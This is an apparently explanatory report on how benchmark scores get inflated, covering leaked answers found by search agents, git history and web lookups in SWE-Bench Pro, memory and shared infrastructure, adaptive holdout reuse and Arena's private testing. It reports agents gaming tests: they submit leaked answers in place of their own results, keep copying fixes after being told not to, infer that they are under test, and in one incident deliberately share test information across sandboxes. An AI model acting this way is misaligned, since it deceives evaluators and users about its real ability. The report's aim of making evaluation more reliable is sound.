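One study tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and checked whether they retrieved any page whose address pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. They retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which contains 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In some cases, the agent calculated an answer, found a different one in the leaked file and submitted the leaked answer instead.

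On GPQA, the agents did no better on the affected questions than on the others, but this doesn't show that the leaks were harmless, because the affected questions may have been harder. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, which produced the drop of about 15% that NIST cites. The rerun showed an effect on one agent's GPQA results that the first comparison had missed. Running the same questions with and without the source is the better test because the difficulty stays the same.

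A drop of 15 points on 3.4% of questions lowers the overall score by only about half a point. Han and colleagues say that a single point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, and that blocking one site removes only that site's leaks. When they limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell as well. This suggests that later pages on other sites also contained answers, though some of those pages may have been useful research rather than leaks.

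Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the content of pages as well as their addresses. They studied medical benchmarks, whose questions circulate widely on exam-preparation sites. A program searched each page for the question's wording, and a judge decided whether the page also gave the answer. A suspicious address was a poor sign of inflated scores. On questions where one appeared in the search results, the main agent tested did better on four benchmarks and worse on two. When a page contained both the question and the answer, the agent's accuracy was usually above 90%. On one older benchmark, it found such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions.

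Frequent leakage may inflate a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it hardly needed those pages. The study's largest estimate of inflation, 4% on the medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, is probably too high. Searches turned up an explicit answer for only three of those 149 questions, which could add two points at most, and weaker clues did not consistently help.

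An evaluator can close this channel by turning off the internet. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, and in its hacking tests it allows only software installation and access to approved sites. Turning off the internet would defeat the purpose of a test of research skills, however. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search, but this works only if the questions did not come from that collection. One agent that seems to search curated sources, such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions came from PubMed articles.

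### Leftovers in the workspace

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes another kind of leak, which Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found in 2026. A model in training had gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump.

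The solutions leaked through the version history, a record of changes that programmers keep with a project's code. The benchmark returned each project to its state before the bug was fixed but left later changes in the history, so the agent's workspace contained the solution. Someone had reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before, and Poolside also found it in several related benchmarks.

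Removing the later history stopped that shortcut. When the team read more transcripts, it found agents looking for the same fixes on GitHub, and then in web archives and software libraries. Blocking GitHub helped, but some tests need it to install software. Telling agents not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Adams and colleagues conclude that no benchmark design can solve the problem while agents have network access. Some cases were also hard to classify, such as an agent that studied a published program for a similar problem, as a good engineer might.

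In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much access to the version history and the web raised models' scores. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and makes the Composer model in the table. A judge read 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, far more often from the public web than from the version history. Jain then removed the history and allowed internet access only for installing software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

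As on Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up many answers it did not need to look up. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its original 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It may still have remembered some fixes from training, which the stricter set-up does not prevent.

The changes also affected the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages:

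| Model, at its highest listed setting | Score with usual access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Under the restrictions, the order of the bottom three models reversed. Their scores are close enough that chance may explain some of the change, but a buyer who relied on the usual scores could easily have chosen the wrong model.

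Leftover material can also reveal that a task is a test, even if it doesn't give the answer. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and failed because the workspace contained a newer version of the program. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Evaluators can remove such material before the agent starts. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes running that benchmark with no network access and no history from after the original bug report. However, fixing a benchmark does not fix the copies people have already made. SWE-bench's maintainers had removed the later history from their files, but Cursor was using older copies. The Center for AI Safety warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that official copies may still have the flaws it fixed in its own version. Two published scores for the same model on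 the same benchmark may therefore come from tests with different leaks.

### What an agent remembers

Many agents now keep notes, files or reusable procedures between sessions. This saves users from repeating themselves, but during a test it can carry an answer, or knowledge of what the scorer rewards, from one attempt to another.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied how one session can accidentally affect later ones when several people share an agent. In one example, a user counting patients tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and gives the wrong number when a later user asks the same question but means the calendar year. The researchers ran each later task with and without the earlier session in memory. Depending on the dataset, the earlier session changed the outcome of 57% to 71% of later runs. Everyday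 rates are probably much lower, because the researchers designed the earlier sessions to conflict with the later tasks and used only tasks that the agent otherwise got right.

They also had a language model remove personal conventions from each session before storing it. In a simulated workplace chat, this cut the rate from 57% to 6%. With two databases of patient records, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% in one and from 60% to 41% in the other, because the agent also stored the programs it had written, and these still followed the old conventions. An evaluator who deletes answers from an agent's notes but keeps its programs could likewise leave answers behind in the programs.

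That study is about errors passing between users, and few studies directly measure how much memory raises test scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives case studies in which an agent practised on the tasks it was later tested on. With its memory of the practice, its score rose from 0.40 to 1.00 on one task and from 0.40 to 0.80 on another. In one session, the agent recognised a damaged presentation file it had seen before and planned to check it against the details it had recorded. These examples show that the effect can be large, but they were selected to illustrate the use of memory, so they don't show how large it usually is.

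A matched design can measure the effect more systematically. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, give an agent a series of related tasks, each in a fresh session. Early sessions contain something worth remembering, such as a user's preference or a correction to an old rule, and later ones test whether the agent uses it. The researchers run each later session twice, with the same instructions, tools, grader and random seed. In one run the agent can read what it saved earlier, and in the other it cannot. The effect of memory is then

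gap = score with memory − score without memory.

Comparing early sessions with later ones is not enough, because the later tasks might be easier. Extra sessions with irrelevant or outdated memories help rule out other explanations for a gain.

All seven models that Xue and colleagues tested in the Hermes agent framework scored higher with memory than without it, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they tried one of the models in another framework, it scored 0.08 lower with memory.

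PAST-Bench treats this carry-over as a skill, but in an ordinary test an evaluator needs to know whether the agent has learned something general or only memorised the items. *SEA-Eval* (2026) has agents repeat an identical task and then attempt similar ones, and treats gains that appear only on the repeats as memorisation. Combining this with the matched design would let an evaluator estimate the leak. Suppose an agent scores 0.50 without memory on both old and new tasks. With memory, it scores 0.80 on the old tasks and 0.60 on the new ones. General learning then accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.30 gain on the old tasks, and memory of the particular items accounts for the other 0.20.

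*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests whether memory carries information from one session to the next by putting long random strings into earlier sessions. A later agent that produces one of these strings almost certainly didn't guess it. But the method doesn't prove that the network was closed, and it can't prevent a leak if somebody accidentally leaves an answer file where the agent can read it.

The simplest way to close this channel is to start every session from the same saved state and delete whatever the session adds. But if people will use the agent with its memory on, a test without memory measures a different product. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) copies the agent's stored memory at intervals and tests the copy on held-out tasks. An evaluator can then discard the copy so nothing from the test gets back to the agent.

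### Infrastructure that runs share

Evaluators often run hundreds of sessions at once, and sessions meant to be separate may share a disk, cache or account. Anything one session can write to and another can read may carry information between them. This can happen without any agent intending it, since an agent in one session may find a file saved in another.

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes deliberately shared information about a test, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since isolated models under test more strictly and now monitors their reasoning, tools and actions more closely.

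Monitoring can reveal what passes between runs only if the monitor recognises it. Evaluators could also measure the effect by adapting the matched design, running the same tasks one at a time on a clean system and then all at the same time. A higher score when the runs overlap would suggest that something useful passes between them. The most reliable fix is to give each run its own storage, accounts and network restrictions, and to destroy them when the run ends.

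### The operator

Even if the agent starts each session afresh, the people who build it remember what happened in earlier ones. An operator who reads a failed run, works out the cause and changes the system carries information from that session into the next. Engineers are supposed to do this, but it becomes a problem when they retest the system on the same tasks and report the score as if the tasks were new.

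Xue and colleagues provide an unusually open example. They read runs in which the Hermes framework had gained little from memory, sorted the failures into five kinds and built a new version, Hermes+, with a remedy for each. They then tested it on the same tasks. The average gain from memory rose from 0.13 to 0.15, but the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.04 for the old version and 0.06 for the new one, so they do not claim a stable overall improvement. When they tried Hermes+ with four other models, the gain rose for one, stayed level for another and fell slightly for the other two. These trials help show whether the remedies suit other models, but not whether they work on other tasks.

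A test can leak into later sessions when the operator reads the agent's failures and changes the system in response. Transcripts will not show this leak, because the agent does nothing unusual. An evaluator can detect it by checking whether the changes help as much on tasks the operator has never seen. If they help only on tasks whose failures the operator has read, the operator has fitted the system to the test.

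A held-out set keeps test contents from reaching the next session as long as the operator doesn't see its questions, transcripts or individual results, although each total score still reveals a little about the set. Once the operator reads the failures to fix them, those tasks are no longer held out, and the evaluator needs new ones for the next measurement.

### Why more runs may not bring more certainty

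Evaluators commonly repeat a test and average the results, expecting chance errors to cancel out. The usual error bar is valid only if the runs are independent, meaning the result of one does not affect another. Shared memory and infrastructure break that independence. The runs then tend to pass or fail together, depending on whether a shortcut is found in one run and passed on to the others.

Suppose there are n runs, each with variance σ², and the average correlation between two runs is ρ. The variance of their mean is

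(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, this reduces to σ² ÷ n. If an agent passes half its runs, σ is 0.5. With 100 independent runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of the average. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error is 16.5 points and the interval extends about 32 points either side. The 100 runs then contain about as much information as nine independent ones. Increasing their number to 10,000 lowers the standard error only to 15.8 points.

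This may not show in the results. An evaluator who calculates the error bar from the spread among the 100 runs will still get about 5 points, because a discovery that reaches every run shifts all the scores together and hardly changes the differences between them.

If the answers are published on a web page and each run finds that page for itself, the runs can remain independent, but the leak inflates all their scores. More runs then give a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

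To get an accurate error bar, an evaluator can repeat the whole batch several times from a clean start and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between batches. When an agent carries memory through a series of tasks, the whole series should count as one observation. PAST-Bench, for example, has 204 sessions but only 26 series, so treating the sessions as independent tests would make the results look much more certain than they are. *Evo-Memory* (2025) reports that some agents' scores changed substantially depending on whether easy or hard tasks came first. Evaluators should therefore vary the task order between batches so that the error bar includes this source of uncertainty.

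## How much a test gives away each time it is used

Given enough scores, an operator who never sees a test's questions or answers can build a submission that fits the test but is no better at the task.

### Learning answers from total scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items. An operator who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random guesses and sees only the total score of each. Most of the lists score between 47% and 53%. Whenever a list scores below half, the operator reverses every answer in it, which turns 48% into 52%. The operator then answers each item by majority vote among the 100 lists. This final list scores about 60%. If the lists also covered items that did not count towards the score, the final list would get only 50% of those right.

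The vote works because each total contains a little information about the hidden answers. With n items, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), here about 1.6 points. After the reversals, the average list is right on 51.3% of the items. On any one item, then, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the correct answer wins about 60% of the time. With k lists, the gain over guessing is roughly

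gain ≈ (1/π) × √(k ÷ n),

as long as the gain is small. Four times as many submissions double it, and four times as many items halve it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Their operator discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, and discarding them would give about 57% in this example. Their proof still holds if the organiser reports scores only to within 1/√n, or about three percentage points on 1,000 items, so rounding to whole percentages gives little protection.

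The main problem is using earlier scores to build later submissions, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. If the operator instead fixes all the submissions in advance, the largest error among their scores grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The table compares the two cases for a test of 1,000 items.

| Submissions | Largest error in any score if the operator fixes all submissions in advance (95% bound) | Inflation from the majority vote |
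|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 49 points |

This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common recipe for building a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst dropped any measurements that did not show the same pattern in both sets, then combined the 500 remaining measurements that best predicted the training labels. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases.

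The analyst had used the held-out cases twice, first to check individual measurements and then to test the result. An operator makes the same mistake by keeping whichever changes raise an AI system's test score and then reporting the final score on the same test.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a rule for leaderboards, also called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and keeps a record of the best score reported to each participant. For each new submission, the organiser

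1. scores it on the hidden items;
2. reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if it beats the recorded best by more than η;
3. otherwise reports the old best again.

With a margin of five points, the operator who submitted 100 random lists would usually see "50%" all 100 times and would not know which lists to combine in a vote.

The rule works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times. A participant's whole history of reported scores therefore contains little information, however many submissions produced it. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported best is very likely to stay close to the true best:

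error ≤ constant × (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3).

The error depends on the number of submissions, k, only through log k, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k. They also show that no rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k ÷ n). That limit is lower than the error this rule guarantees, so a better rule may be possible.

The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the theorem's formula allows an error of 33 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With a million items, it allows about 3 points.

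The Ladder does much better in practice than this worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt simulated the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 items, and the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. A hundred random lists set only about five new records on average, so even with no margin the operator has few useful lists to combine. In the version they simulated, which sets its own margin, a new submission must beat the best one by at least one standard error of the difference between them, which the organiser calculates by comparing the two item by item. This test is lenient, and a submission would pass it by chance alone about 15% of the time.

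They also reran a real contest from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, using 1,785 submissions. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Because the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, this is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder would have corrected a distorted one.

A participant can get around the limit by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test size that guarantees a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the same guarantee requires ten times as many items if an operator has ten accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each participant, which works no matter who owns the accounts.

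The Ladder also withholds information that honest operators want. Someone who makes a real improvement of half a point sees no change and can't tell it from a failure. ReviewBench's rule of publishing only improvements is similar, but unless it also requires a minimum margin, it will let through scores that rose by luck.

### Adding noise and spending a budget

Dwork and colleagues designed a remedy for operators who want an answer to every question. It assumes that they have training data they can use freely and a separate held-out set that only the algorithm can read. The algorithm, Thresholdout, starts with a threshold T and a budget B. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, it

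1. calculates the answer on both sets;
2. compares the difference between the two answers with T plus a small random amount;
3. returns the training answer if the difference is smaller, which reveals only that the two sets roughly agree;
4. returns the held-out answer plus random noise if the difference is larger, and takes one from the budget;
5. stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that researchers developed to protect people's records. It limits how much any single held-out item can affect the answers, so an operator who uses the answers can't gradually fit a system to those items.

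Suppose the operator asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β. Thresholdout can guarantee this if the number of held-out items is of the order of

(ln(m/β) ÷ τ²) × the smaller of B and √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)).

The factor before the multiplication sign is about the size of held-out set that m questions would need if the operator had fixed them all in advance. The rest is how many times larger the set must be when the operator adapts questions to earlier answers. It depends on the budget, which is used up only by overfitted questions, those whose training answer is far from the truth. The operator can therefore ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted ones stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as the method's weakness.

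For tests of realistic size, the constants in the proof are a bigger obstacle. Taken literally, they require about 55 million held-out items to answer 100 questions to within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their experiment. With a threshold of four points and 10,000 held-out items, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the random labels. Its reported accuracy was off by up to four points, compared with 13 points for the ordinary held-out set. When 20 of the measurements did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

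Thresholdout suits a company testing its own system, because the company can compare results on a training set with results on a held-out one. A public leaderboard usually has no training score to compare with, so the Ladder suits it better.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Two studies from 2019 found that years of reuse had not ruined the most popular benchmarks, although these results suggest it should have. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily reused image benchmarks. The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If the progress had come from fitting the old test, the models that did best on it should have lost the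 most on the new one.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants saw their scores on one part of the test data while they worked, and the organisers decided the final ranking on another part, used only once. Comparing scores on the two parts gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason, which is that participants who only check whether their latest submission scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder themselves. Submissions also tend to resemble one another. In the contest that Blum and Hardt reran, the best ones made mistakes on roughly the same items, so hundreds of them probably revealed much less about the test than hundreds of independent guesses would have.

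Large tests also leak more slowly. With 50,000 items, the majority vote over 100 random lists gains only 1.4 points. Many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks, so they lack this protection. The calculation does not apply to them directly, though, because random guessing doesn't fix software bugs.

The 2019 studies are good evidence that ordinary competition between researchers does not quickly use up a large test. They provide little evidence about cases where answers reach a model through files, memory or the web, or where operators can choose which of their scores to publish.

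### Private submissions to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings, on a scale where a language model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Because visitors keep asking new questions, there is no fixed list of answers to learn.

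*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred one. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Publishing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as the worked example of selection shows, but the researchers and LMArena, which runs the site, disagree about how much. The result of the researchers' simulation depends on how far apart they assume the versions are, and they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the assumed spread was arbitrary. It puts the effect at about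 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as fresh votes arrive.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance, but a company that can publish the higher of two chance results still benefits. The intervals extend about 21 points either side. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, though more votes per copy would reduce this. Luck alone can therefore add more than 11 points when a company tests many versions on few votes, but 100 points looks far too high.

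Fresh votes remove the luck but not every advantage of private testing. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates on internal tests, which scored 1097 and 1059. Part of that gap may reflect the real preferences of Arena's visitors, and a company that tests both versions can find out which to publish. LMArena considers this a service to companies and the public because it helps to identify the best model. That is reasonable if visitors' preferences are the target and the company releases the version it tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry did not meet the second condition. Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the ranked model was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

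Private versions also collect prompts from visitors. When the researchers went from one version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The collected prompts are useful because visitors reuse some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 prompts from the site and a judge instead of voters, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

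| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The experiment shows that practice on one kind of question can greatly raise a model's score on a test of such questions, with little effect on its score on another test. LMArena objects that a fixed test with a judge cannot show what would happen with real voters, which is a fair objection about the size of the gain. The MMLU scores also don't prove that the improvement wasn't real, since a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts.

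Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions, but it now marks a released model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with scores that were high by luck, but companies can still learn from the tests what questions visitors ask and what answers they like.

### Why a fixed test rewards narrow training

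Truong and colleagues model the leakage of a test's item distribution as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks people care about, weighted by importance, but knows only some of them. The developer may know of others, but has limited capacity, so improving one skill means giving up some of another. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's best response is to train only for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator does not know every task, no fixed published test can guarantee the best outcome for society.

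Their alternative is to keep the tasks private and grade each model on one drawn at random. The developer then has to prepare for any task that might come up. This can encourage skills that the evaluator has no way of testing, as long as the developer thinks the evaluator might test them.

Suppose people value two skills, A and B, equally, and the developer can reach any two skill levels whose squares add up to no more than 1. The evaluator has tasks only for skill A.

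| What the developer expects | Level of skill A | Level of skill B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only, because the evaluator published the test | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% chance of A, 20% chance of B | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 50% chance of each | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The evaluator's tasks are the same in every row. The average improves only because the developer is less certain about them.

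Truong and colleagues bound the loss to society, meaning the difference between the best possible average and the one the developer delivers:

loss ≤ 4B × TV.

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between how likely the developer thinks each task is and how important it really is. In the middle row, TV is 0.3 and B is 1, so the bound is 1.2, while the actual loss is 0.10. The bound shows which way the loss moves as beliefs improve, but it greatly overstates the loss.

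### How quickly random testing wears out

A score from one random task is too noisy to rank models. If scores vary between tasks with standard deviation σ, averaging the scores from k random tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k. But in the repeated game, the evaluator publishes the tasks after each round, so the developer also learns more about what the evaluator tests when k is larger.

After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer combines this evidence with an initial belief as follows, where |F| is the number of possible tasks:

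new belief = (kt × observed share + |F| × initial belief) ÷ (kt + |F|).

If the initial belief matched what people really need, only the evidence from the test can pull the developer away from it, and

loss ≤ 4B × kt ÷ (kt + |F|).

The table gives this bound as a fraction of B for 400 possible tasks. The loss can never exceed B, so a bound above B gives no information.

| Rounds | 1 task per round | 8 tasks per round | 32 tasks per round |
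|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.36 | no information |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | no information |
| 17 | 0.16 | no information | no information |

The bound stops being useful once kt passes |F|/3, which takes about 17 rounds with eight tasks per round, or about four months for a leaderboard that updates weekly. A tighter version of the same proof would replace 4B with 2B, and the bound would then stay useful until kt reached |F|, at 50 rounds.

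These figures depend on how firmly the developer holds its initial belief. The formula gives that belief as much weight as |F| observed tasks, so a developer with 400 possible tasks in mind needs 400 observations before the evidence counts as much as the belief. A developer who expects the next test to resemble the last would learn much faster, and the evaluator could lose its protection after a round or two.

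### Correcting the test as it leaks

If the test comes to represent what people need, it no longer matters that developers know what is in it. In Truong and colleagues' version of continual correction, the evaluator finds a neglected area in each round and adds tasks similar to the one that revealed the gap. The correction rate, ρ, is the share of the test's weight that goes to these tasks, so with ρ = 0.1, a tenth of the test changes each round.

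Correction gradually removes the test's original bias. At ρ = 0.1, about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. Correction also makes the developer's knowledge go out of date, so the number of observations that are still useful levels off at k/ρ, or 80 tasks when k is 8 and ρ is 0.1.

Some error remains because tasks added around one gap don't match everything people need. In one simulated setting, the bound on this error was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theory guarantees much less than full recovery.

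The evaluator still has to choose how many tasks to use per round. Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the long-run cost of leakage:

cost = σ²/k + k ÷ (ρ|F| + k).

The cost is lowest at

k* = σρ|F| ÷ (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

With σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, k* is about 3.4.

| Tasks per round | Noise | Leakage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
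| 8 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.198 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.444 | 0.452 |

When ρ|F| is much larger than σ², k* is roughly σ√(ρ|F|), so an evaluator who corrects the test four times as fast can use about twice as many tasks. If ρ|F| is no larger than σ², the formula has no minimum and its value keeps falling as k grows, so the evaluator should use as many tasks as possible. When correction is that slow, the developer will eventually learn the test however few tasks each round reveals, and using more tasks at least makes the scores more accurate.

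The exact value of k* is not very reliable. The cost formula omits the factor of 4B from the earlier bound, and restoring it with B = 1 would lower k* from 3.4 to about 1.6. The formula also weights a unit of variance and a unit of lost quality equally, although an evaluator may care much more about one than the other.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested the theory on simulated developers but used real data to determine the skills each task required. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI models on the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. From these questions they built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator began with 90 of them, which used only four of the eight skills.

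In a single round, random testing brought the developer's model close to the best possible one if the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough tasks to train on. Publishing a fixed test did not achieve this, no matter how many tasks the evaluator included. Over repeated rounds without correction, the loss from leakage kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell.

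These patterns match the theory, but the loss in the repeated game reached only about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the worst case that the bounds describe. The simulation used one pool of multiple-choice questions, so it does not show that leakage is harmless elsewhere, but it also gives no reason to think the worst case is typical.

The formula for k* did poorly when the researchers compared it with the best number of tasks in the simulation.

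| Correction rate | k* from the formula | Best k in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 34 |

The formula's predicted best value was too high by a factor of three in one case and too low by a factor of three in the other. Truong and colleagues point out that at ρ = 0.1 a wide range of values did almost equally well, so the error there matters little. But the formula also failed to predict how strongly the best value depends on the correction rate. This may be partly because at ρ = 0.01 the calculation is close to the point where the formula breaks down. The comparison also set σ to √2, although scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

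The advice to correct the test faster before revealing more tasks is better supported than any particular number of tasks to reveal. In the simulation, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the test, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

Tests are hard to update. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year. Some kinds of updating also don't help. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when evaluators keep adding items chosen to defeat the current models. Truong and colleagues' evaluator instead adds tasks for needs the test doesn't cover, which requires knowing what people need.

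Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking the test. The secrecy works only if developers believe that the evaluator might test more than it has shown them, and the evaluator can't easily find out whether they believe this.

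## Planted errors and known answers as a check on reviewers

Evaluators also need to test the reviewers, and these tests too lose value as they are reused. A reviewer's report lists the errors it found but not how many it missed. An evaluator can estimate that number with a seeded audit, which involves planting errors in known places, having the reviewer examine the work, and counting how many of the planted errors it finds. Each planted error is called a seeded item, or seed. A seeded audit needs correct answers only for the planted errors, while a hidden anchor needs one for every piece of work.

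### From planted errors to missed ones

Suppose an evaluator plants 100 errors in a set of papers and the reviewer finds 60 of them, a detection rate of 0.6. In the same papers the reviewer also finds 36 real errors, which people then confirm. If it finds real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the papers contained 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60 real errors, and it missed 24. With r as the detection rate, the general rule is

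missed errors = real errors found × (1 − r) ÷ r.

People have to confirm the 36 because any false alarm among them would raise the estimate. More seeds make the estimate more precise. With 100 seeds, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 0.50 to 0.70, which implies 16 to 35 missed errors. With 25 seeds, the range would be 9 to 52 missed errors.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer does not know the planted errors in advance and that they are about as hard to find as real errors.

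### What a leak does to the estimate

Suppose that a share ℓ of the seeds has leaked, through training data or an earlier session, and that the reviewer finds all of these. It finds the others at its true rate, r. The evaluator then measures

measured rate = ℓ + (1 − ℓ)r.

If r is 0.6 and ℓ is 0.3, the measured rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The evaluator divides the 36 real errors the reviewer found by 0.72, estimates that there are 50 in total, and concludes that the reviewer missed 14, when it actually missed 24.

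| Share of seeds leaked | Measured detection rate | Estimated missed errors (true number: 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.5 |

If the measured detection rate is 0.72 instead of the true 0.60, the estimate leaves out ten of the 24 missed errors. The distortion is worse for weak reviewers. A reviewer that finds 36 real errors at a true rate of 0.2 has missed 144, but the same 30% leak would lower the estimate to 46. Adding more planted errors from the same pool doesn't correct the estimate, just as repeating a leaked test doesn't.

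### Seeds that are easier or harder than real errors

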